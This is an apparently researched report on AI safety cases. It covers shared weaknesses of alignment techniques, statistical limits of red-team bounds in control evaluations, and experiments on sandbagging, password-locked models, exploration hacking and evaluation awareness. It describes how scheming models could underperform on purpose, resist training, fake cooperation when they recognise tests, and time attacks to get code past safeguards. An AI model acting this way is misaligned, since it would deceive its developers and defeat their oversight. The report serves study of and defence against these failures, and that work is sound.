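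Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method misses cases where a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a model that lies competently presumably would.

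### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

Safeguards that share no code or training data can still depend on the same premise, as can separate claims in a developer's risk report. Dung and Mai looked for such premises in seven techniques for making models safe. Three of them train a model on feedback, which comes from people in the first, another AI in the second and a weaker supervisor in the third (*weak-to-strong* training). The other four are *debate*, in which two models argue before a human judge; *representation engineering*, which finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty; *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals; and *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models and a stronger model learns from the combined results.

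Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Deceptive tendencies appear early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
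| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

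Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared weakness, affecting six of the seven techniques. The three feedback methods have almost identical weaknesses, so using all of them adds little protection against these conditions. Scientist AI differs from them most. Wherever Dung and Mai reached a clear verdict on it, they reached the opposite verdict on the feedback methods. But Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to build it. Debate and representation engineering are a more practical pair, and the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation.

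The table records expert judgement, and Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion. A shared entry doesn't give the probability that two techniques will fail on the same model. The comparison covers training and design methods, but not the behavioural tests and monitors whose error rates a developer would want to multiply in a safety case.

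### What an experiment on deception would need

These experiments measure accidental correlation between failures. The students wanted their programs to work, and the models were answering questions or judging claims, so none of the failures came from a model trying to defeat every test at once. The results show that separate construction is poor evidence of independence, but the numbers don't apply to scheming models.

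For a scheming model, the correlation could be much higher, because a single decision to deceive affects its behaviour in every test. It could also be lower, because behaving well under observation and hiding a goal from an inspection of internal activity may take different skills, and a model might have only one of them.

To test whether safeguards fail together, researchers would need models whose hidden goals they already know, probably because they trained the goals in, along with similar models without hidden goals. They would need many separately trained deceptive models, since even thousands of tests on one model show only how well that model hides its goals. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of deceptive models. Among 300 deceptive models, about 3 would pass both tests if the misses were independent, and 30 if both tests missed the same models. Among 20 models, the expected counts would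 be 0.2 and 2, too close to distinguish reliably.

Researchers would have to run every test on every model and publish the joint results as well as each test's average. They could then check whether one test is more likely to miss deceptive models that have already passed another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI systems that write and check software. It divides a checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio shows that the two systems share blind spots.

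The deceptive models would also have to be trying to pass. Researchers could compare models that know about none of the tests, one of them, or all of them. If knowing about all the tests sharply raised the share of models that passed every one, the experiment would have measured the effect of an adversary as well as differences in general skill. Some tests would have to stay secret throughout because an adversary who learns the test cases can optimise against them, as Ghanem warns.

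Even 300 deceptive models might share an artificial weakness if the researchers trained them all the same way. A model that developed hidden goals during ordinary training might conceal them quite differently.

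## Logic and statistics: what a red-team result bounds

The engineering company's red team gets source code past the safeguards in 2% of its attempts, and the company would like to treat 2% as the upper limit on a scheming agent's success rate. Because the red team attacks all the safeguards together, its success rate already reflects any weakness they share, so the company doesn't need to know how their errors are correlated. But the agent is a different attacker, and its success rate could be higher.

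### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Every possible way of attacking a given set of safeguards has some probability of success. Call the highest of these probabilities R*. The red team's attacks come from the same set, so

red team's rate ≤ R*

The red team's result is therefore a *lower* bound on the worst case. Leaving sampling error aside, the company now knows that the best attack works at least 2% of the time, but not how much more often. The agent's rate is also at most R*, but it could still be higher or lower than the red team's. If the best attack works 30% of the time, the agent's rate could be 0.5% or 30%.

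Red-team competitiveness supplies the missing step:

agent's rate ≤ red team's rate

This holds even if the red team's best attack falls far short of R*, provided that the agent's best attack falls at least as far short. But greater skill on average is not enough, because the comparison is between each side's best attack. Suppose the red team knows twenty attacks, none of which works more than 2% of the time, and the agent knows only one, which works 15% of the time. The red team's result is then far too low, even though it knows more attacks. When a listener at a talk by Korbak pointed out that models' abilities are much more uneven than people's, Korbak agreed and said that the red team's search for strategies should ideally be more or less exhaustive.

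The company also has to choose which success rate to report. Suppose the red team tries ten attacks 100 times each. Nine never work and the tenth works 20 times. The overall success rate is 2%, but an agent that found the tenth attack would succeed 20% of the time. The company should use the rate of the best attack and measure it again on fresh attempts, since the highest of ten measured rates is probably a little too high by chance.

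### What the safety case has to claim

In Korbak's sketch of a safety case, three claims support the use of the red team's rate as an upper bound:

- The red team is as effective in the test as a real schemer would be in deployment.
- The safeguards in use are the same ones that the red team attacked.
- The developer can extrapolate conservatively from the test to the whole deployment.

It is hard to keep the safeguards the same. Balesni and colleagues note that human reviewers may grow less vigilant after a long period without incidents, that the setting may change, and that a thief who copied the model's weights could run it with no safeguards at all. They suggest regular mock attacks to check that reviewers still respond. Without such tests, a rate the red team measured against alert reviewers in the first week may be too low by the sixth month.

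The extrapolation can fail because the test tasks are only a sample of the real ones. Korbak requires the test tasks to give the red team a good opportunity to attack, but an agent in deployment can wait for a better one. If one real task in 1,000 offers an unusually good opportunity, 300 randomly chosen test tasks have only a 26% chance of including one. An agent that does several hundred tasks a day would encounter such a task every few days. For more capable models, Korbak would stop treating the tasks as independent draws and simulate what happens if the model chooses the best possible times to attack.

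Balesni and colleagues give four reasons why the claim about the red team's ability may currently be true. A red team can see why an attack failed and try again, while the company will probably catch an agent that fails. The red team can use information and tools that the agent lacks, such as the company's security procedures and a search engine. It can also get help from weaker models that its members trust.

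These advantages depend on the deployment. The agent in Korbak's sketch has internet access, so a search engine gives its red team no advantage. Balesni and colleagues point out that under some safeguards nobody would notice failed attempts for a long time, so the agent could learn from its mistakes too. They were writing in 2024, when, by their account, the best public agents could handle tasks that take a person up to half an hour. They know of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the model, and they are unsure whether that assumption can hold for sufficiently capable models.

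### How much a clean record proves

The company knows even the red team's own rate only from a sample. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. A higher rate is still possible, but the red team would then have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. Even a few successes raise the limit quickly, so if the company's 2% came from 6 successes in 300 attempts, the limit is about 3.9%.

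All these limits apply to the red team, and more attempts can't rule out that the agent is better. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its red team is competitive, and thinks that otherwise the agent would succeed half the time. After 300 failed attempts, it can put the overall risk at roughly 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. After 30,000, the figure is 5.0%. Running a hundred times as many attacks lowers the estimate by only 0.9 percentage points, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the company's doubt about the red team.

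The formula also requires independent attempts, and red-team attempts seldom are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting from scratch with a different person or random seed. If the company's 300 failed attempts came from three such campaigns, the 95% upper limit on a new campaign's chance of success is 63%.

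Milder dependence matters as well. If the red team wrote 12 basic attacks and tried 25 variations of each, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results within each group, the effective number of attempts is

300 / (1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 88

and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. This is the same formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two effective votes. Kaur treats it as a rough correction and recommends a fuller statistical model where the dependence is large. Readers of developers' published results can rarely apply either one. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and none with the information on dependence.

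Kaur also wants testers to measure how often the same procedure succeeds against a system they know is unsafe. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. For a control evaluation, the company could plant known weaknesses in its safeguards and count how many the red team finds. This would be some evidence of competitiveness, though only for the kinds of weakness a person would think to plant.

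### Limits from aircraft software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft met this problem decades ago, at much smaller risks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. Their answer was

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

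A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. By the same reasoning, after 300 failed attacks there is about an even chance that another 300 of the same kind would all fail. The engineering company's agent could have 300 opportunities in a day.

A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as a good track record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a red team whose results had correctly bounded ten earlier models, that gives 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the bound for the eleventh model is wrong. Even 11/12 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, and each new model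 tends to be more capable than the last. The company would also need a way to know that the earlier bounds were correct.

The best-known figures on impractically long testing come from Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Checking a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

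But Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can test it to the same standard of reliability in only 16 days. Butler and Finelli considered this irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. The exception is more relevant to AI agents, because a red team can automate its attacks and run thousands side by side. Running 30,000 attempts may be expensive, but it won't take a century. Judging the results could take longer than producing them, as Butler and Finelli also warn. A leaked file is easy to recognise, but an expert might need days to find subtle sabotage of a research project.

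### Forecasts from small samples

Counting only successes and failures discards information about how close the failed attacks came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in a sample, they estimated the probability p that a model would give a particular harmful answer, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words. Most requests had a very small p, and a few had a much larger one. The largest p rose in a regular way as the sample grew. When they plotted −log(−log p) for the most dangerous requests against the logarithm of the number of requests, the points lay close to a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in a small sample and extended it to larger samples.

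The method used samples of 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the method also predicted how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the bad answer under the worst of tens of thousands of system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

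A developer could use such forecasts to spot a danger before it appears, which isn't possible with a count of zero. However, Jones and colleagues assume that deployment requests come from the same source as test requests, and that attackers don't adapt. A scheming model could break both assumptions. If it misbehaves only when it sees a sign that never occurs in testing, its probability of misbehaving will be close to zero on every test request, leaving no upward trend to extend.

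*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses another gap in the evidence, kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. It develops a running upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. Testers can check the limit after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough. They can't safely do this with an ordinary 95% limit, because repeated checking gives them many chances to stop on a lucky run. On records of real coding agents, the new method gave tighter limits than the standard alternatives.

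Li and colleagues sample inputs at random from expected use, or from another source whose differences they can correct for. An agent looking for a way out of its restrictions doesn't choose at random when to try. The company could still apply the idea to its red team's successful attacks, to estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. In Balesni and colleagues' contest, this estimate would help show whether the red team was close to running out of proposals, though another attacker might still have many.

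### From one attempt to a whole deployment

A deployment gives an agent many chances, so the company has to turn a risk per attempt into a risk for the whole period. Independence comes back into the argument here. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the agent makes 100 attempts:

| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 0.99^100, or 63% |
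| All succeed or all fail together | 1% |
| No assumption | At most 100 × 1%, or 100% |

The last row uses the *union bound*, which states that the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is never more than the sum of the attempts' separate chances. It equals that sum only if no two attempts could both succeed.

Correlation between an agent's attempts lowers the company's risk, whereas correlation between safeguard failures raises it. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, a second attempt adds little to the risk from the first. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the safeguards contain a hole the agent knows about, and the agent can get through only by using that hole, which works every time, the risk stays at 1% however many attempts it makes. An agent that deliberately varies its attacks raises the risk towards the union bound, because each new attack may work in a case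 where all the others fail.

To keep the risk across the whole deployment below 1% without assuming anything about how the attempts are related, the company needs a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per attempt. Even an overall target that sounds modest can therefore require 30,000 failed attacks.

The union bound still assumes that the 1% limit holds for every attempt, including the hundredth. An agent that learns from its failures might start with a 1% chance of success and reach 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) states this condition precisely for attacks with several steps. Its bounds hold only if the success rate from the tests is at least as high as the agent's chance of success after *every* possible history. A limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose every step succeeds in the 1% of deployments where a hidden factor is present,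 and every step fails in the rest. Each step succeeds 1% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a two-step attack a 1 in 10,000 chance. Its real chance is 1 in 100, because the factor that lets the agent through the first step also lets it through the second.

The risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, and the agent makes 100 attempts at single steps per deployment. If every failure sends it back to the start, it completes the attack in about one in 10,000 deployments. If it keeps its progress, it does so in about one in 200. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example with four steps, where testers have tried each step ten times without success. From these results, they can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the attack stays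 below 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if they erase none.

Catching the agent limits how many attempts it gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the company catches a fraction d of the failed ones and then shuts the agent down, the chance that the agent ever succeeds is at most

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

provided that the attempts are independent. With a 1% success rate and half of all failures caught, this comes to about 2%, however long the deployment lasts. If the company catches only one failure in a hundred, it is 50%. Two sets of safeguards with the same red-team success rate can therefore carry very different risks, and a developer should also report how often the red team's failed attempts raised an alarm.

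### Schemers that have already passed a test

The company may want to use both kinds of evidence and multiply the red team's bound by the probability that the agent is scheming. This needs care once the agent has passed alignment tests, because both factors then have to refer to models that passed:

P(harm | passed) = P(scheming | passed) × P(harm | scheming, passed)

The bound therefore has to hold for schemers that passed the tests and, as in the ten-test example, these tend to be the more skilful ones. Suppose the company's uncertainty about its agent is like drawing one model at random from these 1,000:

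| | Honest models | Clumsy schemers | Skilful schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number before the test | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of passing the test | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Expected number that pass | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of getting code out | None | 1% | 11% |

Before the test, 100 of the 1,000 models (10%) are schemers, and the average schemer gets code out 2% of the time, so the risk is 0.2%. The test removes 82 schemers, mostly the less dangerous ones, and leaves 18 among the 918 models that pass, or about 2%. If the company multiplies this share by the pre-test average of 2%, it gets a risk of 0.04%. But half of the remaining schemers are skilful, and on average the 18 get code out 6% of the time. The true risk is 0.12%, three times the company's figure.

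Software testers see a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, so the remaining faults are the ones testing is worst at finding. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Multiplying is still valid if the red team is at least as good as the *most* skilful schemer that might pass; matching a typical schemer isn't enough. In the example, that means using a bound of 11%, which gives a product of 0.22%, safely above the true risk. Without the alignment test, the company's bound on the risk would have been 1.1%, so the test still lowers it by a factor of five.

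Sandbagging can worsen the selection effect if the red team uses the agent itself to carry out the attacks, because the red team's rate may be too low for the schemers that are left.

### One assumption in place of many

A developer who multiplies the results of ten alignment tests has to justify many assumptions. There are 45 pairs of tests, and fully describing how ten pass-or-fail results depend on one another takes 1,013 numbers in addition to the ten individual pass rates. All of these numbers would have to describe scheming models, and nobody has a set of scheming models to measure.

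Correlation between failures is hard to detect when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, the system should fail about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose instead that two programs fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the programs were independent. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be about 300 times too low.

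A control evaluation replaces those assumptions about alignment tests with one about the red team's ability, which can be examined in several ways. An outsider can check how long the red team worked, whether it had the security procedures, and how many planted weaknesses it found. The advantages that Balesni and colleagues list are mostly of this kind. A second red team can also try to beat the first. If it gets code out 8% of the time where the first managed 2%, the company learns that its bound was poorly founded. The company can also be cautious by giving the red team more time and access than the agent will have. With correlated alignment tests, the only fully cautious choice is to assume that they all fail together, which makes the extra tests worthless.

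None of this evidence is conclusive. Suppose two red teams work separately and find 20 and 15 attacks, with 10 in common. A standard method for estimating animal populations would put the total at 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, which leaves 5 attacks that neither team found. But the method assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, they probably aren't, because both teams will find the easy attacks, making the overlap large and the estimate too low.

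Giving the red team an advantage, such as extra time, also produces a result that is difficult to interpret. An engineer who builds a bridge for twice its expected load knows roughly how much safety the margin adds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such arguments need a measurable source of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and that software usually has neither. Nobody can say how much extra skill in the agent another month of red-teaming would offset. Safeguards that can withstand a very strong red team are also expensive and slow, so Korbak would keep the red team only a little stronger than the models of concern. This avoids waste but leaves little room for error if the developer has underestimated the model.

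If a safety case relies on a single assumption and that assumption is false, nothing else supports the case. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put more hope in combining arguments. They outline an argument that a certain kind of training makes a model honest, and suggest adding evidence from staged tests and from the model's internals. With several independent arguments, they write, a developer might have a decent safety case even if each one has flaws. This depends on the flaws being separate. They also don't think that anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch.

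For now, the assumption about ability seems the easier of the two to defend, at least where a model is clearly weaker than the people testing it, but this will get harder as models improve. Korbak argues that, without a research breakthrough, nobody will be able to make a control safety case for a model that outperforms human experts in nearly every field. Human red teams stop improving at some point, and Korbak doubts that help from weaker, trusted models would close the gap. The red team would then need help from a model about as capable as the one it is testing. That model might be scheming too, and could withhold its best attacks.

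A listener suggested that a small model trained only to find attacks might be enough. Korbak replied that testers could check whether a proposed attack works, but even a perfect check wouldn't reveal attacks the model withheld. Because models' abilities are uneven, a model could also overtake its red team in one important skill long before it did so in general, and the test results might not show it. After 300 failed attempts, a red team will calculate the same upper limit of 1% whether the model is slightly less able than its members or far more able.

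## Experiments on how much ability testers fail to draw out

A red team that attacks with the engineering company's own agent can measure only the ability it draws out of that agent. Researchers call drawing out a model's ability *elicitation*, and it can involve better instructions, better tools or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability the model has. If the agent gets code out in 2% of test attempts but could manage 10%, the company's bound is too low by a factor of five, however many attempts the red team makes.

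Testers can fail to draw out an agent's full ability as an attacker in four ways. They may write poor instructions or leave out a tool that the agent will have when deployed. They may give it too little training in the attacker's role. The agent may sandbag, playing the attacker badly on purpose. Or the best attack may be one that no tester has thought of, so nobody describes or demonstrates it to the agent. More time and money should help with poor instructions and lack of training, but may not help against sandbagging, because the agent can adapt to whatever the testers try.

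To measure the gap, testers need to know the model's true ability, and normally they don't. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *possesses* an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words. Testers can hardly ever prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might exist. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

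### Password-locked models

The researchers started with models that could do a task and trained them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a locked model showed its full ability. The researchers then tried to restore that ability without using the password. A simple way to express the result is

share recovered = (ability after elicitation − locked ability) / (ability with password − locked ability)

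On programming and mathematics problems, training on a few good demonstrations brought the share close to 1. Four demonstrations worked almost as well as 512, and one was often enough. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. The effect of the training also spread to abilities the researchers had not targeted, including some they had locked with a different password.

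The method failed in two situations. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, models trained on good explanations still performed well below their level with the password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed that model but didn't reach their own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations they received.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favour the attempts that score well. This requires a way to recognise good answers, but not good demonstrations. It often recovered most of the hidden ability, but only if the model first learned from demonstrations of reasonable quality.

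Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several methods on password-locked models: prompts with worked examples, training the model not to refuse, and training on demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that the methods that trained the model were generally the most effective.

### The auditing games

Everyone in those experiments knew which models were hiding something, but a developer testing a new model doesn't. To study that situation, UK AISI, with colleagues at FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

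Two of the five models underperformed on purpose. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, though the red team had given two of them strange habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. The third honest model, Yew, was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. For comparison, the blue team also had an unpadded copy of the same small model, which it knew was honest.

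In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It judged only one model, Oak, correctly. It was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident answers, so the 95% is probably exaggerated. In the second phase the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It identified Cedar as sandbagging and became less suspicious of one honest model, but also of Oak. It finished with two correct judgements out of five.

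Prompting caused most of the problems. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. Many of these prompts did help honest models, often as much as they helped Cedar, and the team never found a sound way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task worked far better. It always raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak improved by about 35 percentage points. Training on demonstrations of *other* tasks helped only against broad sandbagging like Cedar's, and training against refusals recovered no hidden ability from either sandbagger.

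With its password, Oak scored only 13 points higher than without it. The demonstration therefore either taught Oak something new or released ability that the password had not released. Honest models also gained from the demonstration, by about 10 points in two cases. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

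Such gains are false alarms for an auditor who wants to know whether a model was sandbagging, but they matter much less to a red team that wants a bound. If training makes the attacker better than the deployed agent, the bound is too high, which is the safer error. Taylor and colleagues draw a similar distinction and recommend that, for now, developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, even where they can't detect it.

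The games involved few models, and both final sandbaggers came from the same base model. The tests had clear right answers, whereas an attack on a company's safeguards is open-ended. Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantee and warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

### Why training recovers more than prompting

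Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so if training has given the model a rule for when to underperform, testers have to find an input that doesn't trigger it. Fine-tuning does change the model, and each demonstration makes a good answer more likely in exactly the situation where the rule calls for a bad one. If the model already has the ability, dropping the rule is probably a much smaller change than learning the task, so training tends to make that change first. One example can't teach a model to program, so a large, general improvement after one example suggests that most of the ability was already there.

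Balesni and colleagues call training on examples of optimal behaviour the main proposal against sandbagging, and they list what it assumes. The examples have to be very similar to the test tasks, ideally random draws from the same pool. Three further conditions concern the model and the demonstrations:

- The model can't resist the training.
- The demonstrations come from a source at least as capable as the model would be at full effort.
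- The demonstrations show the approach that works best for this particular model.

For the last condition, they give the example of a model that could solve physics problems by deriving exact answers or by running simulations. If all the demonstrations derive exact answers, training will steer the model towards that method, even if the model is much better at simulation. Testers would then record an improvement but miss the model's best performance.

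Experiments suggest that the condition on the source's ability can be relaxed a little, since a weaker source may be enough where testers can pick out its successes. In *Exploration Hacking*, a model with 14 billion parameters recovered its full hidden programming ability after researchers trained it on only the high-quality answers from a model with 4 billion. The weak demonstrations in the 2024 experiments were often wrong, which may explain why they recovered less.

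The requirement for similar examples is harder to meet. An attack on the engineering company's safeguards takes many steps, and after the first few, the agent's own choices will have put it in a situation that no demonstration covers. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could notice this and start sandbagging again.

The company would also need examples of successful attacks on its own safeguards. Six successes in 300 attempts might be enough, given how few Greenblatt and colleagues needed, but a red team with no successes would have no examples to use. Better safeguards leave fewer examples for training an attacker, so very low success rates are the hardest to check this way. The red team could get examples by attacking weaker safeguards, but those would be less like the real task.

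### Models that avoid trying good strategies

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for examples, but the model has to try a good strategy before training can strengthen it. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

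If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. If a model could succeed often at full effort but tries its good strategy only once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including that strategy.

Jang and colleagues call the deliberate use of this weakness *exploration hacking*. They built models to do it, then tried to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. One model passed about 65% of the tests on programming problems, but only about 20% when given a sign that the task was part of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning on a strongly trained version closed almost none of this gap, while training on good demonstrations closed all of it in about 100 steps.

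On biology questions, how well reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy depended more on how the model underperformed than on how consistently it did so. One model's accuracy rose from 25%, which is chance, to over 50%. Another model, which underperformed in a different way, didn't improve at all, although it followed its strategy less reliably. When the test included a search tool, a third model improved in ordinary use but got worse wherever it saw signs of an evaluation, even though the training rewarded accuracy.

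These results seem to conflict with the earlier success of reinforcement learning on password-locked models. Those models imitated a weaker one, which still occasionally gives good answers, whereas Jang and colleagues' models could reason at length and followed a deliberate strategy for avoiding good answers. But that reasoning also left evidence that let an outside monitor reliably distinguish them from models that were simply less able, even when it saw only their final answers and short justifications. The researchers call this encouraging but expected, since they had trained the models to reason openly about underperforming.

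Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When they had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. They did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when it was in their instructions. The experiment didn't test whether any model could keep holding back through a whole training run.

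Training on demonstrations can work on a model that refuses to explore, but only for strategies that somebody can demonstrate. Reinforcement learning can reward an attack that no tester has imagined, but only if the model tries it and the testers can recognise a leaked file. Both methods may therefore fail on a model that sandbags and knows a strategy its testers don't. None of these experiments measured that combination, since researchers can hide only abilities that they know about.

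### Harder locks

By 2026 some researchers thought password-locked models were too easy to unlock to provide much evidence. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that if a few prompts or a little training restores a hidden ability, the experiment mainly shows that the researchers hid it badly. A failure to restore the ability is just as uninformative if the model has lost it. They therefore wanted a model that withholds only what its overseer would fail to spot anyway, resists elicitation and demonstrably keeps its knowledge.

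Their test task was to find security flaws in 500 short pieces of code. A smaller model stood in for the overseer. On the test set, it found 91% of the easy flaws but only 8% of the hard ones. Before any training to sandbag, the stronger model found 98% and 71%. The researchers then trained the stronger model to report the easy flaws and withhold the hard ones. They used the model's private reasoning, which the blue team couldn't see, to check that the model still recognised the flaws it left out.

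Earlier designs, which the researchers rebuilt for comparison, mostly revealed their hidden abilities after further training. Even training unrelated to code, such as on ordinary conversations written in the style of a pirate, could be enough. The new model withstood prompting, including ten rounds of questions from the overseer model, but only partly withstood training. Finke and colleagues had trained it against some of these methods and held others back for the final test. They don't expect it to resist every method, and stronger ones may well succeed.

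*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method for recovering a hidden ability without any demonstrations. It alters selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. The researchers chose the heads by comparing the model's internal activity when it answered freely with its activity when they wrote the opening of the answer for it. Writing the opening alone recovered some of the hidden ability. They tested the method on a password-locked model and on one trained further to hide the ability in its internal activity as well as its answers. Such methods could help a red team that has no successful attacks to learn from, but if they recovered only part of a real model's ability, the team would not know how much remained hidden.

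### Evaluation awareness

O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test can mislead its testers by underperforming on tests of ability or by appearing more cooperative than it is. False cooperation directly undermines evidence that the model is aligned.

In some evaluations, leading models now nearly always consider that they may be in a test. UK AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

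A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and the 96% rate doesn't show how much the thought changed its behaviour. How well the thought helps the model tell tests from real use also depends on how often it occurs in real use. If it occurred in 90% of real tasks, it would barely help, because the likelihood ratio would be 96/90, or about 1.07. If it occurred in 5% of them, the ratio would be about 19. The high rate in tests also leaves testers few runs for comparison, since they could expect only about 12 runs in 300 in which the model never raised the possibility.

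Anthropic's own audits suggest that such awareness increasingly influences behaviour. According to figures Cheema collects, it shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Cheema's preferred remedy is a model that behaves the same whether or not it notices a test, rather than one that fails to notice. For such a model, a score of 96% would not weaken the evidence.

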